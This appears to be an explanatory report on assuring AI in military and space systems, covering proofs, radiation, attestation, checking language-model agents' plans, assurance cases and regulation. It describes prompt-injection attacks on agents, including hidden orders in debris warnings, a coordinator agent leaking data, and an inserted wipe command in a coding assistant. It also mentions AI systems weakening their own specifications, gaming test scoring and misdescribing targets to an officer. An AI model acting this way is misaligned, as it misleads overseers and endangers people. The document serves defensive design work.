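Language models could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct, because nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof. A program called a proof assistant checks every step with a small, carefully examined core. If a language model invents a false step, the proof assistant rejects it. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018), from the Computing Research Association, an American body, recommends proof assistants as a general remedy for bugs in complicated checking tools.

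The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a similar idea. In the original plan, an AI system would propose a solution together with a proof that it meets a safety requirement within a mathematical model of the world, and a simpler checker would accept or reject it. Someone would still have to make the mathematical model accurate enough to rely on, and for a battlefield that may be harder than writing the proof.

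A checked proof can also prove the wrong statement. If an engineer gave a language model the first draft of the drone's release rule, the model could write code that follows the draft and a valid proof that it does, and the drone could still fire on a withdrawn order. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make a claim true of every program. A claim that applies only when the wind is both below 10 m/s and above 15 m/s is true even of a program that fires at random.

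People therefore have to concentrate on reading the statement and its assumptions. This is less work than reading the code and the proof, but the top-level description of what seL4 should do still ran to about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half the length of the code. An AI system that can edit the statement may weaken it to make its own task easier, so a developer should keep the statement in a file that the system can't change.

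Most AI-written code has not been proved correct. The US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction approved on 31 August, encourages developers to use AI but classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record which models and versions they used to write or test it.

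This is a sensible minimum, but human review is weaker than proof and may become the bottleneck. At one US Navy centre, teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That suggests the reviewers are careful, but a tired reviewer might be less strict. Errors like Remote Agent's are particularly hard to spot by reading, because every line looks reasonable.

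The instruction also exempts software developed with research or prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Many autonomous drones start as prototypes, so a project could build up years of AI-written code before the instruction applies. Reviewing it all at once would be slow and expensive.

Attackers can also target the AI tools. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with over 964,000 installations. The compromised version was available for two days and did no damage only because the attacker had made a syntax error, according to War on the Rocks. Reviewing the code the assistant wrote wouldn't have stopped such an attack, because the tool would have acted directly on the developer's computer. A weapons developer should run such tools on machines that hold neither the signing keys nor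 the only copy of the source code.

### Radiation and stored weights

All these proofs assume that a computer's memory keeps stored numbers unchanged, but radiation in space flips some of the bits. The Cassini probe carried two recorders, each with 2.5 gigabits of commercial memory, and its engineers counted about 280 flipped bits a day in each recorder during the early years of the flight. During a solar eruption in November 1997, the daily count more than quadrupled.

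At Cassini's usual rate, a neural network with 10 million weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, would suffer about nine bit flips a day. Modern memory can have a much lower or higher rate, so developers have to measure the chips they plan to fly. Radiation also damages chips permanently. Google tested one of its Trillium AI chips in a proton beam and reported in 2025 that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose Google expected over five years in orbit. The result is encouraging for commercial AI chips in low orbit, but it concerns accumulated damage, and a chip that survives five years can still suffer bit flips every day.

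The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, which hardly matters. But flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin every output that depends on it. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage, because no single flip can change a weight by more than about half the range the format can represent.

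Error-correcting memory is the usual protection against flipped bits. It typically stores 8 extra bits with every group of 64, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. The computer also has to read through the memory regularly and repair single flips before a second one hits the same group. Some designs use radiation-resistant processors, but these are slow. Deep Space 1's processor ran at 20 MHz, and the mission allowed Remote Agent to use up to 45% of its capacity.

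For calculations, designers can run three computers and take the majority answer. If each gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

*3p² − 2p³*

With *p* at one in 1,000, that is about three in a million. The improvement disappears if all three make the same mistake. Three copies of the Mars Polar Lander's software would all have commanded the engines to shut off too early. Tripling a large neural network also triples its power consumption, and a small satellite may not be able to supply that much power. It would make more sense to triple the monitor and use it to catch bad outputs from a single network.

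### Compressed numbers

Moving a network to the flight computer can also change its behaviour. Compressing the network can add enough error to break a requirement such as the satellite's 5-metre limit. Even without compression, a different chip can alter the results, because computers round decimal numbers after each operation and two chips may add the network's thousands of numbers in different orders. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1.

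These differences are usually tiny, but a proof may depend on a margin that is just as small. The safest approach is to compress the network first, then verify the compressed version using the flight computer's number format and order of operations. Whole numbers make this easier because the order of addition doesn't change the result, as long as the total fits in the available space.

### Checking which model is running

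A signed record shows which weights the owner approved. Hardware attestation provides evidence that a particular computer has loaded them. As the drone's computer starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the hashes into a single value that software can't reset. The last hash covers the model's weights. A checking computer then sends the drone a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the combined value. It signs with a secret key that should never leave the chip. If the signature is valid and the combined value matches the expected one, the drone loaded the approved software and model. The random number prevents an enemy from replaying an old answer.

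Attestation at startup covers only what the computer loaded, so it would miss later changes to the weights caused by radiation or an attacker. The drone should therefore recalculate the hash of the weights in memory during the flight, or keep them in memory that no program can write to. Someone with physical access may also be able to extract the chip's attestation key. In 2025, researchers recovered such keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An enemy who captured a drone might do the same and forge attestations for a different model, so each drone needs a separate key that its owner can cancel.

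*Toward High-Assurance AI* lists attestation among several safeguards that exist in partial form but aren't ready for the largest AI systems. It also distinguishes claims about what a computer executed from claims about a system's properties and about real-world safety. Attestation supports only the first kind of claim, so it can't rule out a backdoor in the approved weights any more than a signature can.

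Jamming is also a problem, because it can cut the radio link a drone needs to answer a challenge from its base. The weapon controller inside the drone could issue the challenge instead and keep the weapon disarmed until it gets a valid answer. The controller would need its own copy of the expected value, and the ground crew would have to update that copy with every new version of the model, or the drone would take off with a weapon it couldn't use.

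## Checking the plans and permissions of language-model agents

Engineers can prove a good deal about the patrol drone's weapon controller and the kernel that protects it, but they can't yet prove how the drone's language-model planner will respond to an untested message. They can still check each plan before the drone carries it out and limit what the planner can do, even if they don't understand the model.

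### Agents already in use

Scout AI, an American start-up, has tested a strike by a group of agents built on large AI models. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes how someone entered a command into the company's software and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. That model delegated tasks to smaller models, of around 10 billion parameters each, aboard an off-road vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck, with nobody intervening during the attack.

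The company says its software follows defined rules of engagement and needs at least another year of development. According to Jacobs, the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate. That could mean ordinary software had checked the order, or only that one model had approved another model's plan. The second would be much weaker protection.

The Pentagon is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to get information to commanders faster, according to a Bloomberg article syndicated by NDTV. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would have humans supervise actions instead of approving each one first.

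In the best-documented example, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes planned with Anthropic's model Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields, and produced a path with waypoints. It wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

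Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. They also reviewed the route. Ground-level photographs, which the model hadn't seen, showed them sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they split that part of the route into shorter segments.

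NASA JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners, but that description fits the first draft better than the final version. The rover also steers itself around obstacles between waypoints. The drives are therefore evidence for the whole process, including the simulator and the reviewers. Even if nobody had corrected the routes, two successes would rule out only failure rates above 78%. The process also needs time for review, which the drone may not have.

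### Why training an agent to obey is not enough

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to follow only authorised instructions. The main threat to this safeguard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads during a task. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that training and input filters both help, but generally rely on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee.

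In the same paper, hidden instructions succeeded in 36.1% of trials against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 against the newer GPT-5.5, when the models had no other protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the attacks used in the test rather than immunity. They cite a large exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

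Even a model that rarely obeys hidden instructions is a poor last safeguard. Suppose the drone's planner obeys one in 1,000. If an enemy gets it to read 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one works is 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. The enemy can also keep refining the wording. If the planner has no command that releases the weapon, no number of hidden instructions can make it release the weapon.

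Agents can also exceed their orders when no enemy has interfered. Some have exploited flaws in how a test scored them instead of doing the task. Filtering incoming messages does not prevent this, because the messages contain no hidden instruction.

Training is still worth doing because an obedient planner produces fewer plans that a checker has to reject, but it should not be the only safeguard against a message triggering a weapon.

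### Plans that software can check

The alternative is to separate planning from acting:

1. The language model turns an order into a short program that uses only listed actions, such as flying to a waypoint or taking a photograph.
2. A checker, which is ordinary software, tests every path through the program against written rules.
3. A simulator runs the plan and rejects it if, for example, the drone would run out of battery before reaching home.
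4. An executor carries out the approved plan, using only the permissions that the task needs.

Plans have to be written in a restricted language so that the checker can follow every possible path. If a plan could download new instructions and run them, a check made beforehand would not cover those instructions.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) applies part of this design to spacecraft rendezvous. A language model turns a plain command into a partial mission plan, and other software fills in the waypoints and calculates the trajectory. In a test of 1,000 cases without the language model, the trajectory software found a solution about 95% of the time when it could adjust the waypoints. This figure therefore doesn't measure how often the plan matches what the operator asked for.

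*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks plans written in a restricted form of Python. The software turns a plan into a diagram of states and uses a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule in temporal logic. If it finds one, it describes the path to the language model, which revises the plan before the agent acts. The team, which includes researchers from Norway's defence research establishment, tested the software on an agent that investigates security alerts and can cut a computer off from its network. The software caught all seven plans that the team deliberately made unsafe.

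Two of the rules would still cause trouble. The team intended one to require human approval before drastic action, but it checks only that the plan has *requested* approval. The team's "safe" plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without using the answer. If the human refuses, the computer still goes offline unless the request tool itself stops the plan. On the drone, a similar rule would let the weapon fire after the officer had said no. The other rule requires every path to isolate the computer eventually, so it would reject a sensible plan that leaves the computer alone after a false alarm.

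The executor's permissions limit the damage when a bad plan passes the checker. Security engineers call this least privilege. The planner's permissions for one patrol might be:

| Tool | What the planner may do |
|---|---|
| Route | Set waypoints inside the patrol zone until 14:00 |
| Camera | Point it and record |
| Authorisation request | Send up to five an hour, each with the original image attached |
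| Order record | Read it |
| Weapon release | Nothing |
| Software and model files | Nothing |

The planner can request a strike but can't carry one out. The limit of five requests an hour also stops a faulty or hijacked planner from sending the officer so many requests that she approves one by mistake.

When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive no more permissions than the task needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces this limit. To test it, the developers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This is a good test of permissions because the result depends mainly on the enforcement software and hardly at all on how well the model resists attack. In their interactive test, the protection reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points.

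### Tracking where information came from

A plan can contain the right steps and still use the wrong data. Information-flow tracking addresses this by labelling every value. As *SPA* (2026) explains, an integrity label records how far the system can trust the value, and a confidentiality label records how sensitive it is. When a program combines two values, the result normally takes the less trusted integrity label.

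CaMeL, a design for language-model agents that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two models. The privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes the plan. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. A program called an interpreter runs the plan, records the source of each value and checks a rule before each tool call.

Suppose the ground station sends the inspection satellite a signed order to inspect its target and to retreat if debris approaches. The satellite also receives unsigned debris warnings from outside tracking services. An enemy hides a false order in one of these warnings, telling the satellite to fire its thrusters towards the target for 40 seconds.

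1. The privileged model reads only the signed order. Its plan is to extract the debris's arrival time from each warning, and to start a preset retreat if that time is less than an hour away.
2. The quarantined model reads the warning. It may well be fooled by the false order, but it can't reach the thrusters and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels that value as untrusted because it came from the warning.
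4. Before every burn, the interpreter checks where the direction and duration came from. Both must come from the signed order, the preset manoeuvres or the satellite's own navigation.

If *trusted* means that both values pass this check, the rule is:

*G (burn → trusted)*

The 40-second burn fails the check even if a badly written plan sends it to the thrusters, so the false order can't set a thruster command, however convincing its wording.

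The enemy can still influence what the satellite does. A false arrival time of 20 minutes from now would make the satellite retreat, because the plan already includes that possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Here it ruins the inspection without causing a collision, but the designers have to ensure that every branch would be safe if an enemy chose when to trigger it.

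A label also records only where a value came from, so a correctly labelled value can still be false. Data from the satellite's camera is labelled as coming from its own navigation, but the target's owner can change what the camera sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a similar weakness in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Altered images got past even the paper's strongest check, which compared the judgements of two models.

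### The cost in usefulness

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these defences, contains 97 tasks involving office work, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) used it to compare CaMeL with a newer system, also called SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which by the 3/*p* rule supports a success rate below about 0.5% for attacks of that kind. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it, while SecureClaw completed 59. The attack success rate against SecureClaw was low, but higher than against CaMeL.

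SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code and had an interest in the outcome. CaMeL did better in the experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues, who used a different model and counted 49 completed tasks. Even so, the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance" seems overstated. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate on a separate set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

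Much of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can read a file, find an unexpected format and adjust. CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it to every tool's description. Stronger models generally plan better under these conditions, so the loss may keep shrinking.

Newer designs try to give the agent more freedom. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which lets a model use tools even after it reads untrusted material, but uses labels to restrict what it can do from then on. With the rules enforced, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. But every model resisted all 105 attacks even without the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much security the rules add.

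*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides better evidence on the trade-off between security and usefulness. With CaMeL's rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a system running the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. In the same study, a newer system called Randori achieved nearly perfect security without losing usefulness. If other teams can repeat that result against attackers who know the design, the trade-off may be a fault of the early systems.

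The amount of computation a design needs also matters on a small aircraft or spacecraft. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used. A design based on another system, Fides, added 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. The drone could probably run the first design but not the second.

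### GURU: leaving the decision to physics

GURU, the product that Grosvenor and colleagues describe, gives the language model a much smaller role. The model translates a person's request into structured records that list each value's type, unit, limits and source, and it helps people review evidence. Narrower learned models propose actions. A rules engine checks every consequential action and its predicted effect against hard limits, and can block the action or pass it to a human. Conventional software that engineers have validated, such as a physics simulation, makes the final decision.

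Most of GURU's measurements come from aerodynamic simulation. On unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases with one attempt each. Switching off the rules in an earlier version reduced a measure of how well the simulation grid captures the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface from 98% to 85%. Removing two of the learned components separately reduced it more, by 23 and 18 points.

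These results show that the rules improve the simulations, but not how many dangerous commands the rules engine would stop, which the satellite's owner needs to know. In a test closer to space operations, a specialised learned model combined with conventional orbital calculations was the best of five methods at estimating collision risk and beat language models trained for the task. This result is a good reason to keep language models out of such calculations.

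Thales' *The harness, not the model* makes the related argument to British defence buyers that the decisive advantage comes from the system around the model. Grosvenor and colleagues object that such a system often still leaves the model in control. Thales and Grosvenor's company both sell what they recommend, but the objection is sound, because extra software makes an agent safer only if it can block an action and the agent can't override the block.

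### Permitted burns that exhaust the fuel

A check on each action can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the inspection satellite has enough fuel to change its speed by a total of 20 m/s and must keep 5 m/s in reserve for a retreat. The checker allows any burn of up to 2 m/s whose direction and duration come from a trusted source. A plan to photograph the target from ten angles uses ten burns of 1.8 m/s each:

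| Burn | Total used | Fuel left | Allowed by the single-burn rule? | Leaves the reserve intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m/s | 18.2 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 14.4 m/s | 5.6 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 16.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s | Yes | No |
| 10 | 18.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | Yes | No |

No enemy is involved and every burn is legal, but the satellite ends up close to another craft without enough fuel to get away. The missing rule has to cover the total. If *u* is the fuel used so far and *b* is the next burn, both in metres per second, the rule is:

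*G (burn → u + b ≤ 15)*

This stops the ninth burn. It must not apply to the retreat itself, or the satellite could not use the reserve when needed.

The running total also has to carry over from one plan to the next. If it were reset to zero for each plan, two plans of 14 m/s would both pass, although the satellite can't carry out both. The executor should keep the total and correct it against measurements from the tank, because a leaking or inefficient thruster uses more fuel than the plan predicts.

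CaMeL's rules don't naturally express such limits, because each rule checks one tool call when it happens. CaMeLoT can check a whole plan, but it works with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the plan has already called a tool, so engineers would need to add a fuel counter. They would also need to cap how many times each loop can run, because the checker treats every loop as if it could repeat indefinitely, so any loop containing a burn would break the fuel limit.

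### Gaps that remain

*SPA* points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules for each tool. The fuel rule exists only because someone thought of running out of fuel, and the same plan might also overheat the camera or leave the antenna pointing away from Earth. The hazard analysis used to write the satellite's requirements can suggest rules for these cases, but nobody can prove that the rules are complete.

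Some requests also tell the agent to follow untrusted text. One AgentDojo task, for example, is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems have trouble with such cases, and treats them as a limit of information-flow tracking in general. If an officer told the drone to follow whatever was in the latest report, tracking couldn't distinguish what she intended from what an enemy had written into it. The system should accept instructions only from a file that an authorized person has signed.

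Permissions also don't prevent an agent from giving a person harmful advice. The drone's planner can't release the weapon, but it can describe a school bus as a rocket launcher in its request for authorisation. If the officer believes it and approves the strike, the order is valid and every software rule is satisfied. This matters even more for the Pentagon's network, because its stated purpose is to inform commanders. According to NDTV, the revised doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

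Labels can reduce this risk if the officer can see them. The display could mark every statement from an untrusted source and show the original image next to the planner's description. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public maps might help by flagging anomalies for human review. Such checks are useful because they don't rely on the planner's description. But an officer with a minute to decide may still accept that description, as the Patriot crew accepted their computer's classification.

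Agents that are safe on their own can become unsafe when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another coordinated the work, and the last sent messages. A hidden instruction in the database couldn't change the plans of the first two, which treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted order and sent private information to an outsider. Scout AI's system, in which a large model directs smaller ones, could have the same weakness if observations from one machine end up in orders to another.

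Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The additional loss of usefulness was small, averaging 3.2 percentage points on the professional tasks. However, the experiments used no rules about data, so they tested whether outside text could change an agent's plan, not whether it could corrupt the contents of an approved message.

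Several agents can each make a correct decision and still cause a problem together, even when they use separate channels. Suppose an officer authorises one strike on a vehicle, and two patrol drones receive the order. Each checks its own record, finds a valid order and no earlier strike, and fires. A shared count of strikes would prevent this, but jamming can stop the drones from updating it. Naming one drone in the order is safer, because the other then never has permission to fire.

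## Assembling the evidence and deciding on deployment

Before the inspection satellite flies, its owner will have a hazard analysis, results from thousands of test images, a proof about braking and a report on radiation damage, probably all from different teams. Somebody has to decide whether together they justify launching. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level safety claim to the evidence for it and records the doubts. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write one since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

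### A case for the inspection satellite

The top-level claim is that the satellite never enters the keep-out zone, the space within 30 metres of its target, while it is inside its operational domain. This claim holds if five narrower claims hold.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: the 30-metre rule, as written, covers every way the two craft could get too close | Hazard analysis, checked by someone who did not write the rule | The target's owner moves it towards the satellite faster than the designers assumed |
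| Sensing: the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres | Tests on unseen images, and comparison with a laser rangefinder | A reflective sheet on the target fools both sensors |
| Monitor: given such an estimate, the monitor always starts braking in time | Proof of the braking rule, and thruster firings on a test bench | Half the thrusters fail |
| Code: the flight software does what the monitor's design specifies | Proof that the code matches the design | The proof covers an older version than the one in orbit |
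| Hardware: the computer runs that software correctly and on time | Radiation tests, timing measurements, and a timer circuit that starts a retreat if the monitor stops | One power fault disables the monitor and the timer circuit together |

Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. A claim can be false even when every piece of evidence for it is correct, so the team has to deal with each defeater separately. The team can find evidence against the doubt, change the design, or ask a named person to accept the remaining risk. For the reflective sheet, the team could wrap a model of the target in foil and measure both sensors' errors. If the laser stays accurate, the team has resolved the doubt for that kind of foil. If both sensors fail in the same way, comparing them in flight won't reveal the error, and the owner may have to limit the satellite to inspecting cooperative targets.

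The word "never" also needs a number. The chance of entering the zone on one approach is at most the sum of the chances that each claim fails:

*P(entry) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅*

This is true even if the failures are related. If each of the five chances is below one in 10,000, their total is below one in 2,000. Doubts about the figures add up too. If the team has 95% confidence in each figure, it can count on only 75% confidence in all five together. Reaching 95% overall requires 99% confidence in each, which for sensing raises the number of approaches needed without a failure from about 30,000 to 46,000. No experiment can measure the first figure, the chance that the analysts forgot a hazard.

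In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (2023), Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd trace this remaining uncertainty to the complexity of both the task and the model, and look for it in three parts of an argument: the stated context, the evidence, and the step from evidence to claim. For the satellite, the assumed Sun angles may be wrong, the test images may be unrepresentative, or the five claims may all be true and still leave out a sixth that matters. They conclude that a case needs both reasoning and measurements, and that its owner must keep revising it after deployment. In a 2020 paper, Burton and other colleagues described a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, a gap that more test data doesn't close.

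### How much credit to give the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance requires a justified claim that failures stay below a stated rate, such as one in a million demands. Careful training and automated tests can improve a model without meeting that standard. They call proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative and prefer to put simpler guards around the AI. The assurance case must then establish how much "credit" to take for the AI's own good behaviour.

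The accident rate that engineers can claim depends heavily on how much credit they take for the learned controller's reliability. In the earlier example, the satellite's controller gave an unsafe command on one approach in 100, and engineers who take full credit for this can claim one accident in 100,000 approaches. If they take no credit, they must assume an unsafe command on every approach, so they can claim only one accident in 1,000, which is the failure rate of the monitor and backup. This claim is much weaker, but it still holds after the controller is retrained.

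Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with how critical industries already handle bought-in software of uncertain origin. They also warn that many disasters happen when every component works correctly but the analysts drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For the patrol drone, the boundary has to include the officer who reads the planner's description of a target, because a case that covered only the drone could be free of errors and still miss how the wrong vehicle gets hit.

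### The claim ladder

*Toward High-Assurance AI* separates claims about execution, bounded properties and real-world safety on an "assurance claim ladder". For the satellite, an execution claim might be that the computer loaded the approved network and ran it. A bounded-property claim might be that the monitor keeps the estimated distance above 35 metres under stated assumptions. The real-world claim is that the satellite will not hit its target.

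Signatures and attestation can support the execution claim, and proofs can support the bounded property. The real-world claim needs the whole assurance case, including evidence that the assumptions match conditions in orbit. In a sales pitch, "formally verified" usually describes a bounded property, so buyers should ask what connects that property to the harm they want to avoid.

The paper defines the "integrity gap" as the difference between what developers claim and what outsiders can verify. It proposes narrowing the gap with a bundle of evidence that a third party can evaluate. In defence, the third party also needs a security clearance, and few people have both the clearance and the expertise.

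### The danger of looking for good news

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, raised this objection in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod is the best-known example of the problem. In September 2006 one of these patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", after 30 years of flying, had undermined it. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser hadn't done its job properly either.

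Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people responsible for the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby respond with Assurance 2.0, a method that requires authors to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and record how they resolved each one. This is a good response, but the authors still choose which doubts to list. It would help to pay a separate team to find new ones, much as DARPA paid professional attackers to break into its own vehicles. There is little measured evidence that any of these methods reduces accidents.

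### Who must approve, and who checks

The American rules are the most specific about autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions and enemy actions, someone will watch for changes in the environment, engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and lawyers have completed a review.

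The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions from senior review are broad. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so is exempt, if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The patrol drone qualifies because it needs an order for a particular target. If the order allowed it to attack any tank in an area, the drone would need the review, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they select equipment rather than people as targets. A missile battery like Patriot would often qualify, despite its record in Iraq. Exempt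 weapons still need testing and legal review.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles or to systems that aren't weapons, so it covers neither the inspection satellite nor a network of agents that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

JSP 936 (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, binds the ministry and the armed forces. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and to get more senior approval for riskier projects. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the Nimrod review, also regulates military aircraft.

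The European documents are weaker. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) makes recommendations that governments and industry aren't obliged to follow. NATO's six principles of responsible use (2021), such as lawfulness, reliability and governability, are a political commitment, and the alliance doesn't approve its members' weapons.

Civil space agencies separate reviewers from projects more clearly. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave engineers outside each project the authority to refuse exemptions from technical requirements. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation programme, which checks critical software, has its own budget. The European Space Agency writes common European standards into its contracts and can require a separate company to check critical software.

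| Source of the rules | Binding? | Who reviews | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Three senior officials | Outside the project, inside the Pentagon |
| JSP 936 | Yes, inside the British ministry | Responsible AI officers and senior officials, with a separate regulator for aircraft | Partial |
| European Defence Agency white paper | No | Nobody | None |
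| NATO principles | Politically only | Member states themselves | Depends on the country |
| NASA practice | Yes, for its own projects | Technical authorities and a separate verification programme | Separate funding, same agency |

International law adds one binding duty. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state makes this determination itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

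None of the military reviewers is fully independent, because each belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon. The Pentagon's director of operational testing has some separation, reporting to the defence secretary rather than to the officials who buy weapons, but Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025. A new robotics command would test weapons it wants to use under the Senate's draft defence bill, which would give the command its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

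### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act's military exclusion also covers systems sold or used exclusively for defence or national security. It depends on the system's purpose, so it applies equally to private contractors and armies. Member states kept control of this area because the EU treaties make national security their responsibility.

The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use systems. If a company sells the inspection satellite's software to both an air force and a telecoms operator, the product falls under the Act, although the air force's own use doesn't. If a police force borrows the patrol drone's recognition software, that use also falls under the Act. The Act's lists of high-risk systems don't name spacecraft, however, so a civil inspection satellite might face few strict duties even though the Act covers it.

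The Act also covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so a model with 400 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A defence ministry could therefore receive a model of the size planned for EUROPA with a civil safety assessment, but that assessment wouldn't cover how the ministry uses the model.

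### The American changes of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Standard methods for testing national-security AI were due within 120 days. The order also requires contractual or other safeguards to prevent companies from disabling an AI system the military depends on or changing it without the government's knowledge. The US government therefore wants much of the same independence from its suppliers that Europe wants from American companies.

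The White House memorandum defines robustness strictly, as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Evidence normally applies only inside the operational domain, so testers would have to decide which outside conditions to cover.

The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of one. The Pentagon may have issued it quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine.

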